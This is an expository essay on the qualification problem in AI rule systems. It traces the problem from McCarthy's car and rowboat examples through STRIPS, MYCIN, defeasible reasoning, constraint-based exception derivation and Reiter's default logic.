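# The qualification problem and endless exception clauses in machine rule systems

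## Rules, preconditions and exceptions

The qualification problem is the difficulty of stating, and of checking, every condition on which an action's success depends. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, named it in 1977. The problem is much older than computers, and it affects rules about what people ought to do as well as rules about what will work. Aristotle thought that most practical reasoning deals with what holds "always or for the most part", yet his logic covers only patterns that hold without exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* traces this mismatch to the very beginning of logic. Anyone who writes rules for a machine faces the same mismatch, because a machine applies rules exactly as written, even though the rules people live by hold only for the most part.

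McCarthy discussed a version of the rule "if the key is turned, the engine starts". The rule is good enough for drivers to rely on every day, but it fails when the battery is flat, the tank is empty, or the spark plugs are missing.

The moral rule "return what you have borrowed" runs into the same difficulty in Book I of Plato's *Republic*, in a passage that Lee (2000) reproduces in *Dilemma from Plato's Republic, Book I*. Socrates is testing the proposal that justice consists in speaking the truth and paying one's debts. If a friend leaves weapons with you while sane and asks for them back after going mad, nobody would say that you ought to return them, or, Socrates adds, that you ought always to tell the truth to someone in that condition. The weapons are a deposit, not a loan, but the duty to return them is much the same. Socrates concludes that truth-telling and debt-paying cannot be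 the correct definition of justice, rather than adding an exception to the rule.

### How a machine holds a rule

In the simplest case, a machine stores a rule as two pieces of text, a condition and a conclusion to draw or action to take when the condition holds. The standard example is MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* gives the general form of its rules: if there is evidence that A and B are true, then conclude that there is evidence that C is true. The builders kept the rules separate from the "inference engine", the part of the program that applies them. The engine links rules into chains, so that "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" lead from A to C. MYCIN mostly works backward along these chains, starting from the question it has to answer and looking for facts that would settle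 it.

According to one MYCIN rule, printed in van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a laboratory stain), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence that it is a bacteroides. The rule gives this evidence a strength of 0.6, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The 0.6 reflects the fact that the conclusion sometimes fails, but a physician cannot tell from it which rod-shaped organisms the rule gets wrong.

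Rules about actions are also used in planning. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state of the world to a goal. The best-known early planner is STRIPS, written at the Stanford Research Institute for Shakey, a robot cart that pushed boxes between rooms. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described each action by its name, preconditions and effects. A precondition is a condition that must hold for an action to be possible or to have its intended effect. STRIPS may use an action only if it can prove the precondition from its current description of the world. It then works out the new state by deleting some sentences from the description and adding others.

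Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, worked through a small case. The robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2, a door connects the two, and the goal is to have a box in room 1. The program proceeds like this:

1. It tries to prove that a box is already in room 1, and fails.
2. It looks for an action whose effects would supply the missing sentence, and finds "push the box through the door". The preconditions of pushing are that robot and box are in the same room and that a door leads from there to room 1.
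3. The robot is not in room 2 with the box, so getting it there becomes a new subgoal. "Go through the door" would achieve this.
4. Going through the door has two preconditions: the robot is in room 1, and the door connects room 1 to room 2. The program can prove both, so the plan is complete: go through the door, then push the box back through it.

The preconditions in step 4 do not mention whether the door is open, whether the floor is clear or whether the robot has any charge left. The plan is correct given those preconditions, but they leave out nearly everything that could go wrong. In *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993), Fikes and Nilsson recall that the state after the robot Shakey carried out a plan often differed from the state the planner expected, because of faults in the robot's model of the world, in its moving parts, or in both. They therefore added a monitor that checked, after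 each step, whether the facts needed by the rest of the plan were true, and that retried a step or called for a new plan if they were not. This is sensible engineering, but it deals with failures after they happen, and the planner still cannot foresee a closed door that its preconditions leave out.

### Why one exception breaks a strict rule

Read strictly, the engine rule is a universal statement: for every car and every occasion, if someone turns the key, the engine starts. If the engine fails to start even once when someone turns the key, the rule is false, even after ten thousand successful starts. The philosopher John Pollock uses the familiar example of swans in *Defeasible Reasoning*. A single black swan in Australia refutes "all swans are white", however many white swans you have seen.

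Pollock also points out that deductive arguments are peculiar because you cannot rationally reject the conclusion without rejecting a premise. A driver who deduces that the engine will start, and then hears nothing, must reject either the rule or the claim that the key turned. Since the key plainly turned, the driver must reject the rule, even though it was a good guide on every other morning.

Keeping a rule and writing an exception next to it does not work in classical logic, because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that new premises never remove a conclusion. If a set of premises Γ implies C, then Γ together with any further premise A also implies C. This is because Γ implies C when C is true in every possible situation in which all of Γ is true. Adding A can only rule out some of those situations, and C is still true in the ones that remain.

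Now apply this to the car. The machine has two premises:

Turned → Starts

Turned

It concludes Starts. Then it learns that the battery is flat. By monotonicity, Starts still follows, exactly as before. Suppose the programmer tries to help by adding a second rule, Flat → ¬Starts (the sign ¬ means "not"). The machine now derives both that the engine starts and that it does not, and from a contradiction classical logic allows any conclusion whatever. To keep the rule in use, the programmer has to open it up and put the exception inside:

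Turned ∧ ¬Flat → Starts

After the first empty tank it becomes:

Turned ∧ ¬Flat ∧ ¬Empty → Starts

Each addition of this kind is an exception clause, an "unless" that names one kind of case in which the rule does not hold. Every clause makes the rule more accurate but harder to use. Rewriting the rule each time is a nuisance, but the more serious problem is that the machine must now prove every negative condition before it can conclude anything. A driver who has heard nothing about the battery expects the car to start. A machine with the strict rule must first establish that the battery is not flat, that the tank is not empty, and that none of the other listed exceptions applies.

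MYCIN's rules show the same pattern on a small scale. Van Melle prints a rule that finds suggestive evidence of *E. coli* when a gram-negative, rod-shaped organism is found in the blood and is thought to have entered through the urine. Two of the rule's six conditions serve as exceptions, requiring that the patient has had neither a genito-urinary manipulative procedure nor treatment for cystitis.

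The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* identifies two problems with writing every relevant condition into a law of nature. The law would be extremely cumbersome, and there are exceptional cases that nobody has met yet, some of which we may not be able to imagine. Even an author with unlimited patience therefore could not list every exception.

The alternative is to give up monotonicity. In nonmonotonic reasoning, a new fact can remove a conclusion already drawn. Several logics work this way, including the default logic that Raymond Reiter published in 1980. Everyday reasoning provides some precedent. A mathematician rejects a proof by cases that leaves a case out, but in an example from the Encyclopedia's entry on logic and AI, someone in a Californian kitchen who wonders whether there is time to wash the dishes before work is right to ignore the possibility of an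 earthquake.

### Exceptions, conflicts, vague terms and missing facts

A missing "unless" is only one reason a rule can give a wrong answer or no answer. People often confuse four problems that have different remedies.

An exception is a case in which a rule's condition holds but its conclusion fails. For example, a rule may say that the engine starts when the key is turned, but the engine won't start if the battery is flat. A rule can have exceptions even if it is the only rule in the system, and adding an exception clause handles at least that kind of case.

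Two rules conflict when the conditions of both hold and their conclusions are incompatible. The Encyclopedia's entry on logic and AI gives an example from a keyboard. Pressing "a" types the letter a, but on the author's computer, pressing "a" while holding the Alt key moves the cursor to the start of the sentence. Someone who holds Alt and presses "a" satisfies the conditions of both rules. A human reader sees at once that the more specific rule should take precedence, but neither rule states that ranking. Adding "unless Alt is down" to the first rule turns the conflict into an exception, which is probably why conflicts and exceptions are so easy to confuse.

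The text supports treating Plato's case as a conflict between duties rather than an exception to one. In the translation hosted by Perseids, Socrates grants that the deposit is still due to the madman "in a sense", though one ought not to give it to him. The reply, citing the poet Simonides, is that friends owe it to friends to do them good and no evil. On this reading, the duty to return the weapons remains, but a weightier duty opposes it. If the case is an exception, there is no duty to return weapons to a madman. If the debt still stands, you presumably have to keep the weapons safe and return them when your friend recovers, whereas a plain exception clause doesn't specify what you owe him afterwards.

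Vagueness is a separate problem from missing exceptions. Consider the rule "return what you have borrowed, unless the owner is not in his right mind". If the owner is drunk, sick with grief or furious with his neighbour, it is unclear whether the exception applies, even if the list of exceptions is complete, because "in his right mind" has no precise boundary. Adding more "unless" clauses does not help much here, since someone still has to decide which cases the phrase covers.

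Finally, the machine may lack a fact. The rule may have its clause about flat batteries and an exact definition of "flat" in volts, but nobody has tested the battery. Programs handle missing facts differently. If the physician cannot supply a fact that a MYCIN rule needs, the program ignores the rule. STRIPS likewise does not use an action whose preconditions it cannot prove. Many databases instead make the closed-world assumption, treating any simple fact absent from their records as false. If a user asks such a database for a direct flight from Detroit to Bologna and none is listed, it answers that there is none.

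The choice matters a lot for rules with exceptions. Under the cautious policy, an untested battery blocks the prediction that the car will start. The closed-world assumption allows the prediction, because a machine with no record of a flat battery treats the battery as fine. This is much closer to what drivers do, but it is only as reliable as the records. The machine predicts a start with the same certainty whether the battery has just passed a test or nobody has entered any information about it.

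### Two kinds of defeater

A machine that relies on presumptions will sometimes have to retract a conclusion. Pollock calls information that forces a retraction a defeater, and he distinguishes two kinds.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of a conclusion. For example, if you have seen many white swans and concluded that all swans are white, an ornithologist's statement that some are not is a rebutting defeater.

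An undercutting defeater undermines the step from the evidence to the conclusion, and leaves open whether the conclusion is true. Suppose you have concluded that all swans are white, but Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that some are not. Simon, whom you know to be reliable, then tells you that Herbert is incompetent. This isn't evidence that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident, but it means you can no longer rely on Herbert's word. Your original conclusion stands again, which shows that a defeater can itself be defeated.

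In the car example, a flat battery is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to expect that the engine will not start. If you learn instead that a previous owner rewired the ignition and left no notes, you have no particular reason to think the engine won't start, but turning the key is no longer much of a reason to think it will. A program that only looks for contradictions will account for the flat battery but not the rewiring, because the rewiring doesn't contradict "the engine starts".

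Plato's madman can fit either description, depending on why his madness matters. The harm he may do with the weapons is a reason against returning them, so it rebuts the reason for returning them. But if a demand made in madness does not count as a real demand, his condition undercuts that reason.

### The two questions

Exceptions like the flat battery and the mad friend are easy to add once someone has thought of them. It is unclear whether the list of exceptions ever ends, or how the person writing the rule would know that it was complete.

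If the list of exceptions cannot be finished, the rule can instead include a catch-all clause, which covers all exceptions without naming any, as in "the engine starts, unless something prevents it". Philosophers have long used a Latin version, *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal". But a rule with such a clause may have no content. The strict rule was refuted the first morning the engine failed to start, whereas a defender of the rule with the catch-all can always reply that something must have prevented the start. It is then hard to see what could count against the rule, or what someone who asserts it is claiming about the car.

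## The qualification problem: why the list of preconditions stays unfinished

McCarthy illustrated the problem with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that holds two people. The cannibals will eat the missionaries if they ever outnumber them on either bank. The puzzle leaves out how boats work, so a program needs that knowledge from somewhere else to solve it. In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), McCarthy tried to write that knowledge down. His simplest rule was roughly that if a boat is at one point on the shore, some things enter it, someone propels it to another point and the things get out, then they are at the second point.

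He called this rule "too rigid to be true", because a rowboat with a leak or no oars may not get anyone across. Adding conditions about leaks and oars doesn't complete the rule. A critic can then demand another condition, that no passing hawk drop a cow turd onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat, and after that bring up an event nobody has thought of before.

McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) returns to the rowboat example. For the boat to be usable, the oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. You can keep adding requirements until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and anyone will still be able to think of another. Stating the conditions in full would take an "impractical and implausible" number of qualifications. McCarthy's claim is about what people can reasonably write down and use, so a complete list might still exist but be far too long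 for anyone to write.

The same paper features a solver whom McCarthy calls an inventive dunce. He suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When you object that the puzzle mentions no bridge, he replies that it doesn't rule one out either. If you exclude bridges, he proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When you give up and tell him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or lack oars, and later that a sea monster might swim up the river and swallow it. Only the obstacles, such as the leak and the monster, correspond to missing preconditions, since the bridge and the helicopter are extra ways of reaching the goal. But he can raise both kinds of possibility because the puzzle's description is consistent with them.

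Researchers in this field use "qualification" for a circumstance that can make an action fail, and they call an action "qualified" when such a circumstance is present. A qualified action therefore fails, which is nearly the opposite of what "qualified" means when it describes a job applicant.

### Three difficulties in one

The best-known example, which Ginsberg and Smith credit to McCarthy in *Reasoning About Action II*, is starting a car. Turning the key works only if the car has fuel, a connected battery, sound wiring and no potatoes in its tailpipe, yet drivers don't check the tailpipe before driving to work.

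Their 1988 paper gives the problem a formal shape. Write p(a) for the preconditions of an action a, C(a) for its consequences, and do(a, s) for the situation that results from doing a in situation s. For every consequence c in C(a), the machine then has a rule:

holds(p(a), s) → holds(c, do(a, s))

If the preconditions p(a) hold now, the consequence holds afterwards. The rule's accuracy therefore depends on p(a), and a complete p(a) would contain a great many clauses. Ginsberg and Smith distinguish three reasons why this is a problem.

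One of the three difficulties is that the machine's language may lack the words to describe an obstacle. A planner whose vocabulary covers rooms, boxes and doors cannot have a precondition about potatoes, because it has no symbol for a potato. A programmer can add the symbol once somebody has thought of potatoes, but cannot add one for McCarthy's event that nobody has thought of. Ginsberg and Smith set this difficulty aside and work on the other two, so their solution covers only obstacles that the machine can already describe.

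Even with an adequate language, it may be infeasible to write down all the qualifications. Checking a complete list might still be intractable, because a planner considers many actions before it settles on a few, and it would have to check the qualifications for each one. In a world of n separate blocks, for example, each block has n − 1 places where it cannot go because another block is already there. That makes 90 facts to work out and store for ten blocks and 9,900 for a hundred, and these cover only one ordinary kind of obstacle.

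Checking a precondition in the physical world also does not guarantee that it will still hold when the action starts. In *The Qualification Problem*, Thielscher points out that a driver who has inspected the tailpipe still has to walk to the front door, sit down and turn the key, and someone may put a potato in the tailpipe in the meantime. He concludes that the absence of a potato should not be an ordinary precondition, because the machine would then have to verify it before every start.

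### An exception that needs an exception

Ginsberg and Smith show that the list of preconditions stays unfinished even without hawks and sea monsters. Their example world contains only a few blocks on a floor and one action, moving a block to a new place.

Suppose the robot wants to move block A to the place where block B stands. The move fails because B is in the way. As a rule, if x is at place l, then moving any other block y to l fails:

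on(x, l) → disabled(move(y, l))

Now join A and B with a rigid rod, like the two ends of a dumbbell. When A moves towards B's place, the rod pushes B along, and B has left by the time A arrives. The rule forbids a move that would succeed, so it needs an exception for connected blocks:

on(x, l) ∧ ¬connected(x, y) → disabled(move(y, l))

Next put a third block, C, just beyond B. The rod still pushes B, but B has nowhere to go, so A cannot move either. The exception for connected blocks now lets through a move that fails. It needs an exception of its own, which Ginsberg and Smith write roughly as follows:

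on(z, l′) ∧ connected(x, y) ∧ ¬connected(y, z) ∧ induced-position(y, l′, move(x, l)) → disabled(move(x, l))

Moving x fails if it would force a connected block y into place l′ and a block z that is not connected to y is already there. The rule excludes the case where z is connected to y because z would then be pushed along too. In that case, there might be a fourth block behind z.

Ginsberg and Smith also give the opposite case, in which a rule about occupied places fails to exclude an impossible move. Two blocks, A and B, hang on a pulley system, so that moving A halfway towards B brings B to the same halfway point. A's destination is empty when the move begins, so the rule doesn't apply, but the move itself puts B in the way. Ginsberg and Smith call such an action self-defeating.

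Each rule goes wrong even without an unforeseen event, because it has to account for the side effects of the move, and the number of possible side effects grows exponentially as the domain becomes more complex. An author who knows everything about the blocks will still struggle to list the exceptions correctly.

### Neighbouring problems

Writers often discuss the qualification problem alongside two others that arise when describing actions in logic. The frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969, is the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. If a robot moves a bookcase, the walls keep their colour and a chest on the floor stays there, but a program that works by strict deduction needs a reason for each conclusion. The ramification problem is the difficulty of stating all of an action's indirect effects. A television on the bookcase moves with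 it, and if the bookcase now covers a ventilation duct, the room may become stuffy.

The three problems overlap. McCarthy guessed that the frame problem might be a special case of the qualification problem, so that a good solution to the qualification problem would also solve the frame problem, but he admitted that nobody had carried out the reduction. Researchers mostly worked on the frame problem first. Vo and Foo (2011), in *Reasoning about Action*, think this order was risky because many solutions to the frame problem assume that actions always succeed, and so ignore the qualification problem.

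The same name also refers to the narrower task of deriving hidden preconditions from general constraints on the world. Kvarnström and Doherty (2000), in *Tackling the Qualification Problem Using Fluent Dependency Constraints*, describe how Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter did this. In one of their examples, a robot can paint blocks, but an emperor allows at most one yellow block at a time. Their method uses the emperor's rule to compute a precondition for painting a block yellow, namely that no other block is already yellow. Kvarnström and Doherty object that nothing would physically stop the robot from painting a second block yellow. The action would succeed and break the rule, but the method treats it as failing.

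Vo and Foo regard this derivation as a special case of McCarthy's problem. Thielscher draws a sharper distinction. A plan is correct only if the derived preconditions provably hold, while McCarthy was concerned with preconditions that the machine should be able to take for granted, as a driver does when assuming there is no potato in the tailpipe.

Obstacles also differ in how they affect an action. Following Michael Gelfond and colleagues, Thielscher calls a qualification strong when it makes the action impossible and weak when the action happens but does not have its usual effect. If a robot's gripper jams, it cannot move the block at all. If the gripper drops the block halfway, the robot has performed the action, but the block is in the wrong place. An action with several effects can also produce all but one of them. In Vo and Foo's example, a shot makes a loud noise and empties the cartridge,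 but the victim survives because he is wearing a bulletproof jacket. Making "the victim has no jacket" a precondition of shooting would be odd, since we would expect the noise and the empty cartridge either way.

The kind of obstacle depends on how you describe the action. The potato makes it impossible to start the engine, but anyone can still turn the key, so the potato is a weak qualification for turning the key. Authors also define the terms differently. Kvarnström and Doherty call a qualification weak when the action may or may not succeed, as when a drunk passenger tries to board a plane and the airport staff might not notice.

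### The argument that no list is complete

McCarthy's examples suggest an argument that he did not set out in steps. It can go like this:

1. An action succeeds only if no circumstance that could make it fail is present.
2. The author of a rule for the open world does not fix in advance which objects and events can turn up.
3. For any finite list of named obstacles, something could turn up that is not on the list and would make the action fail.
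4. Therefore, the absence of every obstacle on the list does not guarantee that the action succeeds.

The conclusion follows from these premises, and it is hard to dispute that an action needs the absence of whatever would make it fail. McCarthy comes close to stating the claim about objects and events when he says that we are not willing to delimit in advance what may prevent the use of the boat. The argument depends mostly on the claim that there is always one more obstacle. Whenever someone proposes a list, a critic finds a gap, which is good evidence for that claim but doesn't prove it.

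Vo and Foo put the claim more strongly, writing that there are "potentially infinitely many" conditions, some of which the reasoner may never have thought about. But infinitely many obstacles don't prove that the list must stay unfinished, because one broad condition can cover infinitely many of them. A hull can have a hole in infinitely many places, and "the hull has no hole" rules out all of them. A defender of lists can likewise use "the engine has a clear exhaust" to cover the potato, the hawk and anything else that might block a pipe.

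Preconditions broad enough to cover every case tend to restate that the action will succeed. "The boat is in working order for this crossing" leaves nothing out, but you can only establish it by knowing that the crossing will work. McCarthy's first boat rule arguably has this flaw. Read literally, it remains true when the oars are missing, because a boat without oars never gets propelled to the other shore and the rule's condition is not met. But that condition also makes the rule of little use for planning, which requires predicting whether setting out will get the boat across. A useful list has to consist of conditions that someone can check beforehand, and whether a finite number of those could cover every case is an open question.

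The conclusion is only that a list of preconditions cannot guarantee success. A list can still be very useful without that guarantee, as a pilot's checklist is. But even if a list happened to be complete, its author would have no way to know, because failing to think of another obstacle is also what one would expect if the list were incomplete.

### Closed worlds

In some domains the list of preconditions is finished. In chess, a king may castle only if neither the king nor the rook has moved, no piece stands between them, the king is not in check, and the king neither crosses nor lands on a square that an enemy piece attacks. No critic can add another precondition, because the rules of chess determine what can happen in a game. The argument that the list stays unfinished assumes that whoever writes it does not fix in advance what can happen, so it does not apply to chess.

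Puzzles are closed in a similar way. According to McCarthy, people who pose and solve puzzles assume by convention that nothing exists except what the puzzle mentions or what follows from it and common knowledge. The computer scientist Saul Amarel represented the missionaries puzzle with three digits, for the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. If one missionary and one cannibal row across, the state becomes 220. No combination of digits stands for a leak, so a leak cannot occur in this representation. Amarel's version is complete because it lacks the words for such things, a lack that Ginsberg and Smith count as a difficulty.

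But somebody has to decide that those three digits are enough, and that decision relies on the knowledge McCarthy wanted to formalise. He considers it cheating to write into the puzzle that the boat is the only way across and that nothing can go wrong with it. He remarks that if six people came to you on a real riverbank with this problem, you would treat the absence of other objects as a hypothesis, and might look for a bridge.

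Physical machines show the limits of this objection. Thielscher contrasts the open world with the environment of the robot Shakey, which was artificially closed, so its makers did not have to deal with disturbances from unexpected sources. This seems to overstate how closed Shakey's rooms were, given how often its plans turned out differently from what the planner had predicted. The planner used a closed description that did not cover everything that could happen to the wheels and the floor. Thielscher makes the same point about toy blocks on a real table. The textbook rule lets a robot move any block if nothing is on top of the block or its destination. But a real block may be stuck to the table, the gripper may be stuck, or the robot may have run out of energy. Similarly, a chess program has a complete list of conditions for castling, but that list does not cover everything that could stop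 a robot arm from lifting the king off a wooden board.

So closed worlds are exceptions to the argument, and a lot of useful software runs in them. People close these worlds by writing the rules of a game or by agreeing to ignore everything outside the description, but someone who needs to cross an actual river can't do that.

### Exceptions from general constraints

Ginsberg and Smith proposed a more ambitious solution, in which a machine works out the exceptions from a few general facts, so nobody needs to write the list. All the failures in the block examples occur because two objects cannot be in the same place. A machine given this one constraint should be able to derive the exceptions.

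The obvious way of using the constraint, however, can give the wrong prediction. Suppose A is on the floor, C is on B, and the robot tries to put A on B. The machine computes the result by adding "A is on B" to its description of the world and deleting as little as possible to keep the description consistent. It correctly deletes "A is on the floor", but it also deletes "C is on B", because B can hold only one block. It therefore predicts that the move succeeds and removes C from B as a side effect, when C should have blocked the move. Nothing in the logic distinguishes the wrong deletion from the correct one.

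Ginsberg and Smith's remedy is to suspend the constraint temporarily. The machine computes the result of the move as though several blocks could share a place, then checks whether the result violates the constraint. If it does, another block is in the way and the action fails.

This works in all of their cases. When A goes on top of B, C is still there, so the two blocks would share a place and the move fails. With the dumbbell, the rod carries B along, no two blocks coincide, and the move succeeds. With C behind the dumbbell, B ends up in C's place and the move fails. With the pulley, A and B meet at the halfway point and the move fails. If the machine can drop the assumption that the pulley holds, it predicts instead that the move succeeds and the pulley breaks. A single constraint replaces the rule, its exception and the exception to the exception. Storage for the constraints does not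 grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain, as it does for a full list, and confirming that nothing blocks an action takes essentially no time beyond computing its result.

This makes preconditions easier to write and check, but someone still has to tell the machine which constraints can block which actions. For example, the constraint that a running engine has a clear exhaust is consistent both with a potato keeping the engine from starting and with the engine blowing the potato out. Ginsberg and Smith note that a potato in the exhaust nozzle of a space shuttle would surely not prevent take-off.

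They also concede that some preconditions follow from no constraint in the machine's database, as when a robot cannot lift a stack of blocks or a bookcase is too heavy to move. They answer that such cases are rare, since adding the constraint that heavy objects cannot be moved covers the bookcase. But that constraint has exceptions of its own. A trolley can move a heavy bookcase, for example, so a critic can raise the same objection to the new constraint.

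In the same year, Marianne Winslett raised a different objection in *Reasoning about Action Using a Possible Models Approach*. She argues that the underlying method treats a description of the world as if it were the world. It deletes as few sentences as possible, on the assumption that this changes as little as possible in the world. In her example, Aunt Agatha gives orders to a robot called Tyro, which is in a living room with two ventilation ducts in the floor. She asks Tyro to put the television on one of the ducts, and the machine records "the television is on duct 1 or duct 2". Then she asks for duct 1 specifically. The machine adds "the television is on duct 1" and keeps the older sentence, which is still true. Finally, she asks Tyro to take the television off duct 1. The machine replaces the newer sentence with its negation but keeps the older one, and together they imply that the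 television is on duct 2. In fact, it could be anywhere except on duct 1.

In another of her cases, the predicted outcome depends on whether someone wrote down a fact that the machine could have derived. The newspaper lies on one duct, and Tyro moves the television onto the other. If the description includes the sentence "the room is not stuffy", the method allows either the room to become stuffy or the air to blow the newspaper off its duct. If that sentence is left out, the method allows only the stuffy room, even though the sentence still follows from the rest of the description.

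These two examples concern how the machine updates its description. A longer version of Winslett's paper gives counterexamples in which the test for blocked actions also produces wrong answers. Her method minimises changes to possible states of the world instead of changes to sentences. It avoids the errors about Agatha's room, but she had algorithms for it only in special cases.

Ginsberg and Smith say that deriving exceptions from constraints can be combined with other ways of computing results, so the criticism does not apply to that idea. Kvarnström and Doherty identify a limit of the idea itself. If two robots act at the same time, their actions may together violate a constraint that neither would violate alone, for instance when both put a block in the same empty place. The constraint implies that at least one action must fail, but it does not determine which one, or whether both do.

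The constraint method therefore answers the argument when the person writing the rules has the right vocabulary and knows the physics of the domain. In those cases, a few sentences can replace an enormous list of preconditions. The method cannot handle obstacles that the vocabulary does not cover, the difficulty Ginsberg and Smith set aside at the start.

### A number in place of the list

Someone used to thinking about risk may doubt that the unfinished list matters. Sea monsters and potatoes in tailpipes are improbable, so the machine could presumably assign each a tiny probability and proceed.

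McCarthy rejected this suggestion. He doubted that a situation involving missionaries, obliging cannibals and a rowboat has a probability at all, so it is hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge given that situation. More importantly, he thought the suggestion gets the order of reasoning wrong. To assign probabilities you need a sample space, the set of possibilities among which you divide the probability. People who hear the puzzle think of the normal case first, and usually they never construct a sample space that includes bridges and monsters. A method that begins with a sample space can't start until the list of possibilities is complete, and that list stays unfinished.

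Tenenberg and Weber, in *A Statistical Solution to the Qualification Problem*, found a way around the second reason. Their machine records how often the action has succeeded when certain preconditions held, rather than estimating the probability of each obstacle. Suppose the car has started on 95 percent of the occasions when someone turned the key. Then everything that can stop it from starting, including causes nobody has named, accounts for the other 5 percent. That figure includes the potato, even if the machine has no symbol for potatoes. The sample space has only two members, starting and not starting, so nobody has to think of the obstacles first.

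The estimated probability that a car will start changes with new information. In one example, the car starts 95 percent of the time overall, 70 percent of the time in cold weather, and 90 percent of the time in cold weather with extra-strength antifreeze. The machine uses the probability for the most specific group of cases for which it has useful statistics. It can also use probabilities to calculate how risks accumulate. If the starts are independent, the chance that the car starts twice in a row is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, but the chance that it starts on thirty mornings in a row is only about 21 percent. A machine that assumes each time that the car will start would not predict a failure during the month, so it would have no reason to carry jump leads.

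This seems to be a good answer for repeated actions, because it doesn't need a list of preconditions that guarantees success. But it does need a record of similar cases, which raises what statisticians call the reference class problem, the problem of choosing which past cases to use in predicting the next one. A driver may want to know whether this car will start on a cold morning, after two weeks in a street where children have been playing with potatoes. The more precisely he describes the case, the fewer past cases match it, and soon none do. Tenenberg and Weber accept that no completely specified class is obtainable, but argue that broader classes are still useful because they average over whatever the description leaves out. That is true as long as the new case resembles the old ones in the respects that nobody recorded. If the children's game is new, the 95 percent figure is out of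 date, and the machine will not detect this until the car has failed to start several times.

McCarthy's first reason also still has some force, because nobody has recorded how often strangers with this particular problem get safely across a river. The single figure is also of little use after a failure. The 5 percent covers both the flat battery and the potato, so a driver cannot use it to decide where to look first. With even a short, unfinished list, he would know to start with the battery.

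## How default rules work, and where they go wrong

A default rule lets a machine draw a conclusion as long as nothing known counts against it, so the machine can act without a complete list of exceptions. Similarly, a driver who knows a few of the things that stop cars assumes that the engine will start, and thinks about those things only if it doesn't.

Programs used default rules before anyone had a logic for them. In *On Reasoning by Default*, Reiter surveyed the defaults already in use in artificial intelligence, including the closed-world assumption and rules with exceptions. He judged that some had clear advantages over strict rules in what they could represent and how much computation they needed. In 1980 he and McCarthy each published a formal version of the idea. Reiter added a new kind of rule to logic, while McCarthy kept the ordinary rules and changed which possible situations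 the machine considers.

### Reiter's default logic

The conclusions of default rules, according to Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, are best seen as beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn. A default rule has three parts:

prerequisite : justification / conclusion

The machine may draw the conclusion if it has established the prerequisite and the justification is consistent with everything it believes. It needs no evidence for the justification, as long as its beliefs don't imply that the justification is false. In the notation of *Reiter's logic for default reasoning*, a theory is a pair (F, D), where F is a set of sentences the machine takes as facts and D is a set of default rules.

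The engine rule becomes:

Turned : Starts / Starts

If someone has turned the key, and it is consistent to believe that the engine starts, then conclude that it starts. Suppose that F contains two sentences, Turned and Potato → ¬Starts. The machine then reasons as follows:

1. Turned is a fact, so the machine has the prerequisite.
2. The facts would imply ¬Starts only if there were a potato in the tailpipe, and no sentence mentions one. The justification is therefore consistent.
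3. The machine concludes Starts.
4. From Starts and Potato → ¬Starts, ordinary deduction gives ¬Potato.

In step 4 the machine has come to believe that the tailpipe is clear, although nobody has looked at it.

Now someone finds a potato in the tailpipe, and the programmer adds Potato to F. The facts now imply ¬Starts, so the justification is no longer consistent and the rule doesn't apply. The machine concludes that the engine won't start, and it drops both Starts and ¬Potato. With the strict rule, the same discovery led to a contradiction until the programmer rewrote the rule, whereas the default rule needs no change.

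The phrase "consistent with everything it believes" hides a circle, because what the machine believes depends on which defaults it applies, and which defaults it may apply depends on what it believes. Reiter's definition of an extension, a set of beliefs that a machine could reasonably end up with, deals with the circle by guessing and checking. Take any candidate set of beliefs E, and rebuild it from the facts in stages:

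E₀ = F

Eᵢ₊₁ = Th(Eᵢ) ∪ {γ : some rule α : β / γ is in D, α is in Eᵢ, and ¬β is not in E}

Th(Eᵢ) is the set of everything that follows logically from Eᵢ. The next stage consists of Th(Eᵢ) and the conclusion of every default whose prerequisite is in Eᵢ and whose justification is not ruled out by E. The candidate E is an extension if the union of all the stages is exactly E.

The check removes beliefs that have no support. Before anyone finds the potato, you might guess a set of beliefs that includes ¬Starts, meaning the engine fails to start. That guess blocks the engine rule, so rebuilding the set produces only the facts and their consequences. These don't include ¬Starts, so the guess fails. Only the guess that contains Starts is unchanged after rebuilding.

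The engine rule is what Reiter calls a normal default, because its justification and conclusion are the same sentence. In some rules the two need to differ. McCarthy gives the example that it is unsafe to cross train tracks if there may be a train on them. The justification is that a train is on the tracks, and the conclusion is that crossing is unsafe. Someone hurrying to catch that train should take the bridge, but he shouldn't come to believe that the train has arrived, because he would then think he was too late and give up.

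Undercutting defeaters call for the same freedom. Suppose again that a previous owner rewired the ignition and left no notes. The normal engine rule still applies, because a rewired ignition doesn't contradict "the engine starts". The programmer can block the rule by strengthening its justification:

Turned : Starts ∧ ¬Rewired / Starts

Once the machine learns about the rewiring, it makes no prediction either way, which is the right response to an undercutting defeater. But the programmer had to write an exception into the rule, as with the strict rule.

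Rules of this more general kind can also leave the machine with no extension, and so with nothing it may believe. One example is a default that allows the machine to conclude ¬P whenever P is consistent with its beliefs. A guess without ¬P fails the check because the rule applies and adds ¬P, while a guess with ¬P fails because it blocks the rule needed to derive ¬P. Reiter proved that a theory whose defaults are all normal always has at least one extension.

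It can have more than one. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, and a machine might have these two rules:

Quaker : Pacifist / Pacifist

Republican : ¬Pacifist / ¬Pacifist

Applying either rule blocks the other, so the rules produce one extension in which Nixon is a pacifist and another in which he isn't. The same thing happens when two moral reasons, each written as a default rule, favour incompatible acts.

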